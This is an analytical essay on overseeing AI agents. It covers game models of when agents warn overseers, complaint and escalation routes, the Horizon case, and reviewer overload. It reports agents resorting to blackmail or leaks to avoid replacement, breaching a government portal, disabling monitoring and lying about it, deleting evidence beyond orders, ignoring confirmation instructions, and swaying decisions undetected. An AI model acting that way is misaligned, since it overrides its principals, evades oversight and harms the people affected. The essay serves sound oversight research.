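*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the agent's choice to play or ask and the human's choice to trust or oversee, but only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the agent knows whether its proposed action is sound. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator on the floor cannot see this, and she has no background in robotics.

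| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the bracket is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Dropped item | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Toppled stack, blocked aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Average value | | +430 | −840 |

The operator knows only that 30 per cent of such proposals are hazardous. She expects 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 from letting the robot proceed and nothing from stopping it, so she trusts it. She would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34.

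Asking the operator a question adds a loss of 100, which she and the robot share. If she treats the question as routine and trusts the robot anyway, asking increases the loss from 840 to 940. The robot predicts this and does not ask, so the stack probably falls. Both want to avoid the accident, and the operator would stop the retrieval if she knew what the robot knows.

Suppose both sides understand in advance that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A question then raises the operator's estimated probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1, and she halts the retrieval. The robot still does not know whether she minds the hazard or would want the retrieval to go ahead regardless, and Tong treats the two as equally likely. When there is a hazard, asking saves 840 with probability 0.5 and always subtracts 100, for an average gain of 320. Hazards arise in 30 per cent of cases, so the average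 gain per proposal is 0.30 × 320 = 96.

By the same calculation, asking is worthwhile for the robot if the chance that the operator minds, multiplied by 840, exceeds 100, so that chance must be above about 0.12. The frequency of hazards does not affect this threshold, because under this convention the robot never asks about a sound shelf. Rarer hazards reduce the convention's total benefit but not the benefit of any one question.

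The accident happens when the robot has good reason to think its overseer would care (above a threshold of 0.12) but the overseer has too little reason to worry (at or below a threshold of 0.34). Tong attributes the overseer's threshold to communication that is not credible, since the threshold disappears once a question has an agreed meaning. This is a coordination failure. The robot stays silent and the overseer trusts it, and this habit is stable because neither can improve matters by changing alone. It would also be stable, and better, for the robot to ask questions and the overseer to halt it.

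A good safety record makes the bad habit easier to fall into. If only 5 per cent of proposals were hazardous, the operator would expect about +367 from trusting the robot and would need much stronger evidence to stop it. Some warnings are false alarms, and she can tolerate fewer of them when hazards are rare. If the robot always asks when there is a hazard, and hazards occur in 30 per cent of cases, a question would raise her estimate of the probability of a hazard above 0.34 even if the robot also asked about 80 per cent of sound shelves. With hazards in 5 per cent of cases, it could ask about no more than roughly 10 per cent of sound shelves for a question to have the same effect. The agent that Overman and Bayati trained asked at 3.9 per cent of safe steps on average, but at 19.3 per cent in one training run. If hazards occurred in 5 per cent of cases, the operator would be right to ignore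 questions from a robot that asked at the higher rate.

### What repeated rounds can teach

Tong also considers a hazard that persists from one round to the next, so that the operator can learn from accidents. In the warehouse, a single retrieval from the broken shelf is enough. After a toppled stack or dropped item, she would know whether the bracket is broken. Even a normal pick, which is twice as likely with a broken bracket, would raise her estimate from 0.30 to 0.46. Learning this way costs 840 on average.

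Subtler faults take longer to detect. Tong proves that the expected number of rounds before the overseer starts to intervene is roughly *L*/η, where *L* is the distance in log-odds between her current belief and her threshold, and η is the average information each outcome carries about whether the action is hazardous. Suppose visible incidents followed 6 per cent of hazardous actions and 5 per cent of safe ones. With the same starting belief and threshold, Tong's bounds give an expected wait of about 180 to 360 rounds. Harms that are slow to show up like this are common in office work. For example, a customer who leaves because of a clumsy message looks much like one who was leaving anyway.

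The robot can shorten the wait by asking whenever there is a hazard, even though the operator will ignore the first question. In this version she acts on a question only from the following round, so the robot loses 100 on the first question and the accident still happens. From then on she knows about the hazard and halts each retrieval. Asking is better than always staying silent if the chance that she minds exceeds 0.12/γ. This threshold is slightly higher than before because the benefit arrives a round late. Tong leaves open which mixture of waiting and asking would be best.

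This route to credibility relies on the model's assumption that the operator already knows the robot asks only about hazards, which is why one question makes her certain. Without that knowledge, she would have to keep a record of the robot's questions and learn from it as accidents confirmed them. A robot that used to ask about everything would first have to overcome the doubt its earlier questions had created.

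### When the agent wants something else

All these games assume that the human and the agent want the same, or nearly the same, thing. That assumption can fail even when the agent isn't scheming. A robot that earned 100 points for each completed retrieval and lost none for toppled stacks would never ask, because asking could only lose it those points. A sales agent scored on the number of accounts it clears has a similar reason not to mention Dana's calls. Rauba and colleagues also cite evidence of sharper conflicts from experiments in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

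*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of how informative warnings can be in such cases. In its model, a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't itself affect either side's payoff and the sender is free to lie. Crawford and Sobel showed that when their preferences differ, the sender will report only a range that contains the truth, and that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

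*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple model that fits oversight well. Suppose the danger of an action is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The overseer wants the strength of her intervention to match the danger, and the agent always wants it weaker by a fixed amount, *b*. If she believed exact reports, an agent with *b* = 0.1 that faced a danger of 0.7 would report 0.6. She would learn to correct for this, the agent would lower its reports further, and exact figures would become uninformative.

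Coarse reports can still be credible because a lie would change the overseer's response by a large amount. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The overseer responds with an intervention of 0.85 if the report is "above" and 0.35 if it is "below". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the agent would like an intervention of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Above 0.7 it prefers the stronger response and below 0.7 the weaker one, so it has no reason to lie. Wolitzky's equations give the most that an agent can credibly convey at each level of bias.

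| Bias *b* | Reports the overseer can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact danger |
| 0.05 | Below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87 |
| 0.10 | Below or above 0.70 |
| 0.20 | Below or above 0.90 |
| 0.25 or more | None |

As the agent's interests diverge from the overseer's, it can credibly warn of only the gravest dangers, and eventually of none. Until then, the overseer can believe a warning because it goes against the agent's interest. Reassurance loses its value much sooner. With a bias of 0.2, the overseer can infer from the absence of a warning only that the danger is below 0.9. If she can only answer yes or no and the agent wants a yes whatever the truth, as the robot rewarded for each retrieval does, she learns nothing from its messages.

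These are upper limits. Wolitzky notes that an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing always exists, even if both sides want the same thing, and the failure in Tong's warehouse is similar. The penalty for asking in Tong's model discourages idle questions, but it gives a biased agent no reason to volunteer a warning it would rather withhold.

The theory may be too pessimistic about AI agents, because it assumes a sender that lies whenever lying benefits it, while developers train language models to be honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where agents can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Honesty training could place an agent between the two, as if lying carried a penalty. But the overseer cannot see how strongly this training restrains the agent in a given case, and she seldom knows the agent's bias,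 so she cannot tell how much to discount what the agent tells her.

### Making a warning count

An agent and its overseer must both know what a warning means before the case arises. Wolitzky points out that more becomes possible when the sender can commit to a rule for what it discloses, or the receiver to a rule for how she responds. A company can make the first commitment by having ordinary software, rather than the model, decide when to ask the account owner. The software could hold back any change to "lapsed" if the owner's calendar or mailbox shows contact with the customer within sixty days, and send the owner a question that names the entry. The company can make the second commitment by adopting a policy that the change waits until the owner answers. The rule for asking has to be narrow, because an owner who receives a question about every account will soon approve every change without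 reading the questions.

Such a rule also moves the agent towards verifiable disclosure. If every request to retire an account must include the calendar search, a missing search is a reason to refuse. The overseer needs only to check that the search record is there and be sure that the agent could not have edited it. She does not have to work out what the agent "knows", which was Kolt's difficulty with a duty to disclose.

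A fixed signal still fails if the agent can avoid triggering it, so the overseer also needs information that does not pass through the agent. In Tong's warehouse, an operator who minds the hazard has an expected payoff of +49 per retrieval if she trusts the robot blindly. If a tilt sensor on the shelf sent accurate readings directly to her, she would stop the hazardous retrievals and expect 0.70 × 430 = 301. The sensor would therefore raise her expected payoff by up to 252 per retrieval, whatever the robot's goals. This assumes she may halt the robot without waiting for it to ask, which the rules of both Tong's game and the Oversight Game forbid.

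A second AI system could supply the independent view. Wolitzky shows that two informed senders can keep each other honest if the receiver responds to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike. Two agents that both want their task to proceed might therefore report truthfully if conflicting reports halted the work. But they might also agree on a false report, and Kolt warns that monitoring agents are open to the same failures as the agents they watch. Simpler checks, such as a sensor, a phone bill or a call to the customer, fail for different reasons.

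However, independent information cannot replace an agreed signal. Garber and colleagues also modelled an overseer who, much like Tong's operator, infers nothing from the fact that the agent has asked. Better information of her own can lower the joint payoff, because she acts on it with more confidence while still missing what she should have inferred from the agent's question.

Neither measure reveals how often the agent stays silent when it should ask. Finding that out takes a police patrol of the cases in which it raised no question. Each month, the sales manager could phone ten customers whose accounts the agent retired without asking. If three of them are in the middle of a renewal, she learns, without reading the agent's reasoning, that she can't rely on its silence as a sign that an account is dead.

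## Making a complaint about an agent

A manager who phones ten customers a month learns about only ten accounts, so the company depends on complaints to learn about the rest. The person complaining must know that an agent acted, identify the action, hold evidence that the agent did not write, have standing (a recognised right to have the objection considered) and feel safe from reprisal. Dana learned of the withdrawal only because the agent's message appeared in her sent folder. Her customer saw only a message under her name, so if it complained at all, it would probably complain about her.

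### Learning that an agent acted

Even a national government can wait months to be notified that an AI agent has breached its systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending and that the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

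| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
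| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Closer monitoring would have led OpenAI to find the breach sooner, and a deadline would have shortened the 29 days before it sent the email. The last nine days of delay were largely the government's, so a faster supplier would not have removed them.

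Australia had to rely on OpenAI's account to judge much of the damage, but it could check one important claim because it knew what its own portal held. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, confirmed that the portal held only aggregate data.

OpenAI published a policy on such disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, six days after it emailed Services Australia. Any employee may flag an incident, and investigators then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a limit of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed limit, even though they include those that may require notice to a third party, where an outsider most needs to be told.

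The company that owes people notice of an agent's actions also decides which actions warrant it. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed its agents' activity on a dormant German wiki because the activity did not amount to a security incident. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that the company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly. In those cases, the people affected, or somebody watching on their behalf, had to work out that an agent was responsible.

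### What public documents describe

Someone who knows that an agent acted still has to find out where to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, an audit of 63 public artifacts by Shi and DiFranzo, examines how much of that route outsiders can see. They chose 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks, all detailed enough to show how an agent's actions reach the outside world.

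One framework divides an agent's action into seven stages. Permission establishes who authorised what, and the action changes something. A trace preserves evidence of the change. A checkpoint lets somebody intervene before the consequence, and validation tests the result against evidence that does not come from the agent. Recovery repairs the effect, and contestation lets a person challenge it and obtain a review. These stages track what the agent did, while the seven links from notice to repair track what happens to an objection. The two sequences meet at contestation, where Dana's ticket would have to be connected to the agent's edit.

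One researcher coded each document, counting a function as present only if the text described it explicitly and in enough detail to recognise its role. A general mention of a "human in the loop", for example, counted only as a partial checkpoint unless the document made clear when the human stepped in and for which actions.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
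| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the coder judged the function inapplicable to one document.)

The counts measure only what is publicly documented. A firm may run an excellent complaints desk that no research paper mentions, and a paper about how agents use tools has little reason to describe one. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge this limit, and they report no second coder's ratings. The effect of any coding errors would vary by row. If half the partial ratings for contestability were too strict, the clear cases would rise from 1 to 15, still far below the 37 for traces. The same correction would raise checkpoints from 6 to 26, so the finding about checkpoints depends much more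 on how strict the coder was.

Public documentation itself matters to outsiders. An employee can ask a colleague where to send a complaint, but a customer who cannot find the route cannot use it, however well it works internally. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties. Only one document clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was a general work on designing contestable AI that did not describe an agent.

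Shi and DiFranzo propose, but do not test, a scheme in which every consequential action carries an identifier that appears both in the developer's log and in the notice to the person affected. That person would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a correction. The withdrawal message would tell Dana's customer that an agent had sent it and give a reference number to quote. Dana could dispute it without reading the prompt or the IT department's full log, which might contain other people's mail. The company would have to keep records long enough for someone to discover an error, but it could limit the intrusion by deleting them on schedule unless they were in dispute.

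### Evidence the agent did not write

A reference number is useful only if the record behind it is true, and an agent that controls the records can falsify it. If the sales agent's report would read "no contact for sixty days" whether or not Dana had phoned, the report is no evidence either way. A manager who treats it as evidence is relying on the agent's own account to judge a complaint against it.

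A complainant who has to choose between the system's log and the agent's explanation should ask for the log first, because it deserves more trust. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for a risk report covering February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent also used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs in any of these cases. In October, OpenAI reported an agent that had weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it to the user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

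The log is safer only while the agent cannot edit it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent manages a company's internal messages. An employee has discovered fraud and intends to report it to the authorities, and later messages suggest that he is injured and trapped. The chief executive orders the agent to delete everything the employee sent. One model deleted the three messages, then deleted two linked ones on its own initiative, saying this would protect the firm from liability.

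The agent in that simulation acted for its principal against the person complaining, rather than to hide a mistake of its own, and it needed only permission to delete. Software that lets an agent add entries but never change old ones would prevent the agent from tampering for either reason, though an executive with an administrator's password might still get round it. A copy outside the company's control protects the complainant from both the agent and the executive. In a small dispute, the telephone company's bill may be enough of an outside record.

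### The Horizon precedent

The best-documented failure of complaints against a computer's records involved Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the British Post Office. Horizon followed fixed code and was not an AI agent, but the people who disputed its figures lacked almost everything a complainant needs.

From 1999, subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local Post Office branches, used Horizon to record their sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they pay it. The Post Office dismissed many who couldn't and prosecuted hundreds. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

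The system gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. At the end of a trading period they could pay it or accept it as a debt, and anyone who disagreed had to phone a helpline. Former subpostmasters told Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry that helpline staff had assured them nobody else was having the problem. Each knew only of their own unexplained loss and had no reason to suspect a pattern. The pattern began to emerge in 2009, when *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories and other subpostmasters recognised their own experiences in them.

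Subpostmasters who disputed a shortfall in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could get only limited reports from their branch terminals. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon to the Post Office, kept the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 claimants, that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

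The law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts returned to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it does not. Subpostmasters could rebut this presumption only with records that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Parliament quashed subpostmasters' convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

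A high overall success rate is a poor reason to presume that the computer is right in a dispute. Suppose a system shows a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and theft from the till causes a real one equally often. The system is right about 99.99 per cent of accounts, yet half of the shortfalls it shows are false. The sales manager makes the same mistake if she rejects Dana's complaint because the agent classifies nearly all accounts correctly. She should ask how often the agent is right when the person who knows the account objects.

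In one respect, a complaint about an AI agent may be harder to prove than one about conventional software. Engineers can rerun fixed code on the same data and look for the same bug. An agent that repeats a task may take different steps and reach the right answer, which can make the agent appear to work even though the complainant's record is still wrong.

### What silence means

A head office that hears of few disputes may wrongly conclude that its system works, because people also stay silent when they do not know about errors, think they are the only ones affected or are afraid to speak.

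Suppose a company runs 100 agents, of which 20 misbehave. Each of the 20 harms one person, and nobody files a false report. If 80 per cent of victims complain, the company receives 16 complaints. Of the 84 agents without a complaint, 4 are bad, so the chance that any one of them is misbehaving is 4.8 per cent. If only 10 per cent of victims complain, the company receives 2 complaints, and 18 of the remaining 98 agents are bad. The chance is then 18.4 per cent, only slightly below the 20 per cent the company would have assumed without any information from complaints.

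More witnesses help if each decides independently whether to report. If ten people could each report an agent and each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a misbehaving agent would go unreported about 35 per cent of the time, and silence from all ten would lower the estimated chance that the agent had misbehaved to 8 per cent. But ten people who fear the same manager, or hear the same assurance from a helpline, tend to stay silent together, and in the extreme case their silence is no stronger evidence than one person's.

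Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analysed what happens when an agent deliberately makes people afraid to complain. Their model has a principal, an agent who may misbehave and a monitor who sees what the agent does. The monitor can send the principal an unverifiable message, and the principal decides whether to intervene. The agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

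If a principal acts on every complaint, and only on complaints, each intervention proves to the agent that the monitor complained. The agent can then threaten to retaliate against the monitor if anyone investigates, and never has to carry out the threat if the monitor is too frightened to complain. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (2013), an early draft of the paper, calls the result "silent corruption", in which the principal receives no complaints, makes no interventions and sees nothing wrong.

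The remedy is to make the principal's response reveal less about who reported. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a complaint arrives in a given month. If the principal investigates every complaint and nothing else, an investigation reveals that someone complained. If the principal also investigates in 30 per cent of the months without a complaint, only 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 27 per cent of investigations follow a complaint. Threatening to retaliate after any investigation then has a downside for the agent, who must either retaliate repeatedly against people who said nothing or stop carrying out the threat.

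*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), the working-paper version, proposes introducing such a policy by first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement while keeping constant what each intervention reveals about whether someone complained. A manager might begin by investigating 10 per cent of the time after a complaint and 5 per cent otherwise. Once complaints arrive, she could raise these rates to 80 and 40 per cent. Because an investigation is twice as likely after a complaint in both cases, the chance that an investigation followed a complaint stays the same, at about 18 per cent if complaints are made in 10 per cent of months.

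These extra investigations are police patrols in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and here they also protect the people who raise alarms. They take time. A manager who must not respond too predictably will also sometimes leave a justified complaint uninvestigated, which is hard to defend if the agent will soon repeat the error.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that hiding an employee's name can fail to protect them when an auditor investigates their organisation soon after receiving their confidential report. The paper therefore studies randomised audits that give each potential reporter a measurable degree of deniability. It builds on randomised response, a survey method in which chance determines some of the answers, so no single answer gives a respondent away.

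Whether this applies to AI agents depends on who would retaliate. The sales agent has no obvious reason to threaten Dana, but her manager may have one if he championed the agent, as may a supplier whose contract is up for renewal. An agent that hands out sales leads could also penalise her unintentionally, if it learned to favour colleagues whose accounts it can close without a dispute. The calculation about silence holds in all these cases because it depends only on how many victims report, not on why the others don't.

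Random checks would do little to protect Dana herself. Only she knew about the phone calls, so any investigation that mentioned them would identify her. When only one person knows the decisive fact, the company has to protect them from reprisal directly, for example by keeping anyone with a stake in the agent out of decisions about that person's pay.

### Who can get a hearing

Dana's customer has a stronger grievance than she does, but it is in a weaker position because it has no manager to write to. The 43 disputes studied in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* suggest that who complains depends on the harm. Individuals usually complained after a tangible loss of their own. When the harm was diffuse or hard to trace to a single system, public-interest groups tended to act for the people affected. Unions and professional bodies sometimes objected before any harm had occurred.

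Institutions resisted these complaints in six ways. They denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted people's ability to object, justified the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made tactical concessions. An AI agent makes it easier to deny responsibility, because the company can blame the supplier and the supplier can blame the company's settings. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* therefore advises complainants to document harms and establish who supplies what early on. Its cases are well documented and often prominent, so they give little indication of how many complaints went unanswered.

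The paper also recommends basing a challenge on procedural rights, not only on technical grounds. Dana needs the log, the sixty-day rule and her phone records to prove that the agent misclassified the account, but she needs only the message to show that the agent sent it in her name without asking her. The procedural complaint might not restore the offer, but the company cannot answer it by pointing to the agent's accuracy.

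### Rights to complain, to an explanation and to review

The law can give people standing to complain where a company's own policy does not. The main provisions in the European Union and Colorado cover different parts of a complaint and apply from different dates.

| Provision | What it gives | Applies from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act | 2 August 2026 | The complainant gains no right to a remedy |
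| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 | It covers only certain high-risk uses and cannot reverse the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Whistleblower protection for people who report breaches | 2 August 2026 | It protects people who learn of a breach through work, so most customers fall outside it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest a decision | 25 May 2018 | It covers only decisions based solely on automated processing |
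| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Notice, correction of personal data and human review after an adverse decision | 1 January 2027 | It covers listed fields, and only the attorney general can enforce it |

Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it does not have to resolve the complainant's case. A complaint can therefore lead to an inspection without getting the complainant any remedy. An agent can also do harm without breaching the Act, as the sales agent probably did.

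Article 86 comes closer to what an affected person needs. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in areas such as employment, education or credit, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main duties for these systems, including keeping logs, to 2 December 2027. Until then, a person may ask for an explanation from an organisation that has no duty under the Act to keep the evidence needed to give one.

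*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) notes that European rules provide for explanations without specifying whether they should cover the individual decision or the whole system, or whether people should receive them before or after the decision. A description of how the sales agent generally ranks accounts would not tell Dana's customer why it lost its offer.

Human review has a longer history in Europe. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people contest significant decisions made solely by automated means and demand that a human intervene. A company might try to avoid this by having a manager approve whatever the system proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as the decision itself where a lender draws strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court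 looked past formal authority to real authority. Only individuals have this right, so a business customer like Dana's cannot use it to recover a renewal offer.

A 2024 Colorado statute would have given people an explanation of adverse decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires human review only as far as is commercially reasonable, which favours the company when review is expensive. Individuals cannot sue under it, so a person whose complaint the company ignores has to persuade the attorney general to act.

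Enforcement can fail even when a regulator sides with the complainant. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes a dispute in which European authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, for breaching the GDPR. The company did not comply, and it had no establishment or assets in the EU for the authorities to act against. An agent's supplier could also be beyond the complainant's reach, even if it is able to change the rule that caused the harm.

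Dana's complaint falls outside almost all of these provisions. A sales account is not a high-risk use, she is not reporting a breach of the AI Act, and the decision concerned a company's contract. Whether anyone considers her objection depends on her employer's own rules and on whether the manager who receives it has time to read it.

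## Escalation when agents outpace their reviewers

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority, time or knowledge. Dana escalates if she takes her complaint to her manager's boss, and the sales agent escalates if it asks a person before it withdraws an offer. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 documents and found a clear description of escalation in only 7. A usable escalation rule has four parts.

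| Part | What it fixes | In the sales team |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which cases go to a person | Any message that withdraws an offer |
| Recipient | Who receives the case, and who is next if nobody answers | Dana, then the manager after two hours |
| Evidence | What the recipient sees | The draft, the customer log and a search of Dana's calendar |
| Stopping effect | What waits for the answer | The message stays in the outbox while the agent works on other accounts |

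Without a stopping effect, escalation is only a notification, and Dana loses her veto while the case sits in a queue.

An escalation trigger works best when the agent cannot skip it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) calls this kind of oversight cooperative, because it relies on the agent to ask. Under enforced oversight, other software blocks the action until someone approves it.

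An escalation trigger also has to describe something people can recognise. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might differ more or less than these simulated ones, but a rule to escalate "anything risky" leaves the choice to whoever applies it. Naming a specific action in the rule, such as sending a message that withdraws an offer, avoids this problem.

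### Who starts the escalation

A person, the agent or an automatic monitor can start an escalation, and each leaves the agent with a different advantage.

A person can bring facts the agent lacks, as Dana can with her phone calls. But she first has to find out what the agent has done, so the agent keeps the advantage of speed.

An agent can raise a case before it acts and include information nobody else has seen. But it still knows more than the people overseeing it, because they hear only about the cases it raises. Like the warehouse robot with the broken shelf, it may have reason to stay silent, or it may not notice a problem at all. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. An agent won't escalate this kind of overreach if it doesn't notice that it has exceeded its task.

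A monitor is software that checks the agent's actions against a rule or with another model. It works at the agent's speed and does not rely on the agent to report itself. But it catches only what its rule covers, and if it reads a log the agent can edit, the agent still controls the record of its actions. A monitor can also flag cases faster than people can decide them, so the agent keeps its advantage in volume.

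Even a perfect monitor cannot make up for poor decisions by the people reviewing its escalations. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. For one group, a language model chose which actions to escalate, and it escalated all seven. Participants in that group approved 46 per cent of them.

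### The arithmetic of load

Suppose a company runs 40 agents and each takes 15 consequential actions an hour, for a total of 600. A rule escalates 5 per cent of them, or 30 an hour. Reviewing these at four minutes each takes 120 minutes, so the company needs two people who do nothing else.

If 30 cases arrive each hour, a single reviewer must either let a backlog build or spend less time on each case. At four minutes a case, she decides 15 an hour and the backlog grows by 15. After eight hours, 120 cases are waiting, which is another full day's work. To keep up, she can spend only two minutes on each case.

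Two reviewers can only just keep up with the average rate at which cases arrive. Arrivals are uneven, and two people who are already busy every minute can never catch up after an unusually busy hour. With three reviewers, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of just under two minutes, assuming cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others. Each reviewer would be idle for a third of the time, which a manager looking for savings may mistake for waste.

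The rule also leaves 570 actions an hour that nobody looks at. If 1% of those are mistakes, about 46 mistakes go through in an eight-hour day.

Extra reviewers do not help if the harm is done before they can start. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In that time, a reviewer spending four minutes on each order could have examined 11 of them.

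*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Knight Capital to challenge an argument in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, and inferred that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Knight Capital's losses involved no stealth, only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls.

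Barrett and colleagues also object that DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work or how quickly those reviewers can intervene. They doubt the comparison with employees, because a model works faster, can produce more than people can read, and may run as many copies with the same fault. Companies also have an economic incentive to relax their checks. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind relied on human oversight without establishing that it would work. They do not claim that severe harm will follow, and this evidence does not show that it will.

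### How review fails while the procedure still runs

An overloaded channel can appear to work because every case still receives a decision. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can scrutinise. They warn that this condition can last a long time before any particular failure gets through.

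Saturation weakens review in several ways. Automation bias leads reviewers to trust the system's output instead of forming their own judgment. Repeated requests cause approval fatigue, and reviewers start to approve by reflex. Over time, people who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over a task, its user does less of the work and follows it less closely, and so is least prepared when a rare, serious error needs a human decision. They add that careless approval could spread if developers train agents on what users approve, because tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review harder.

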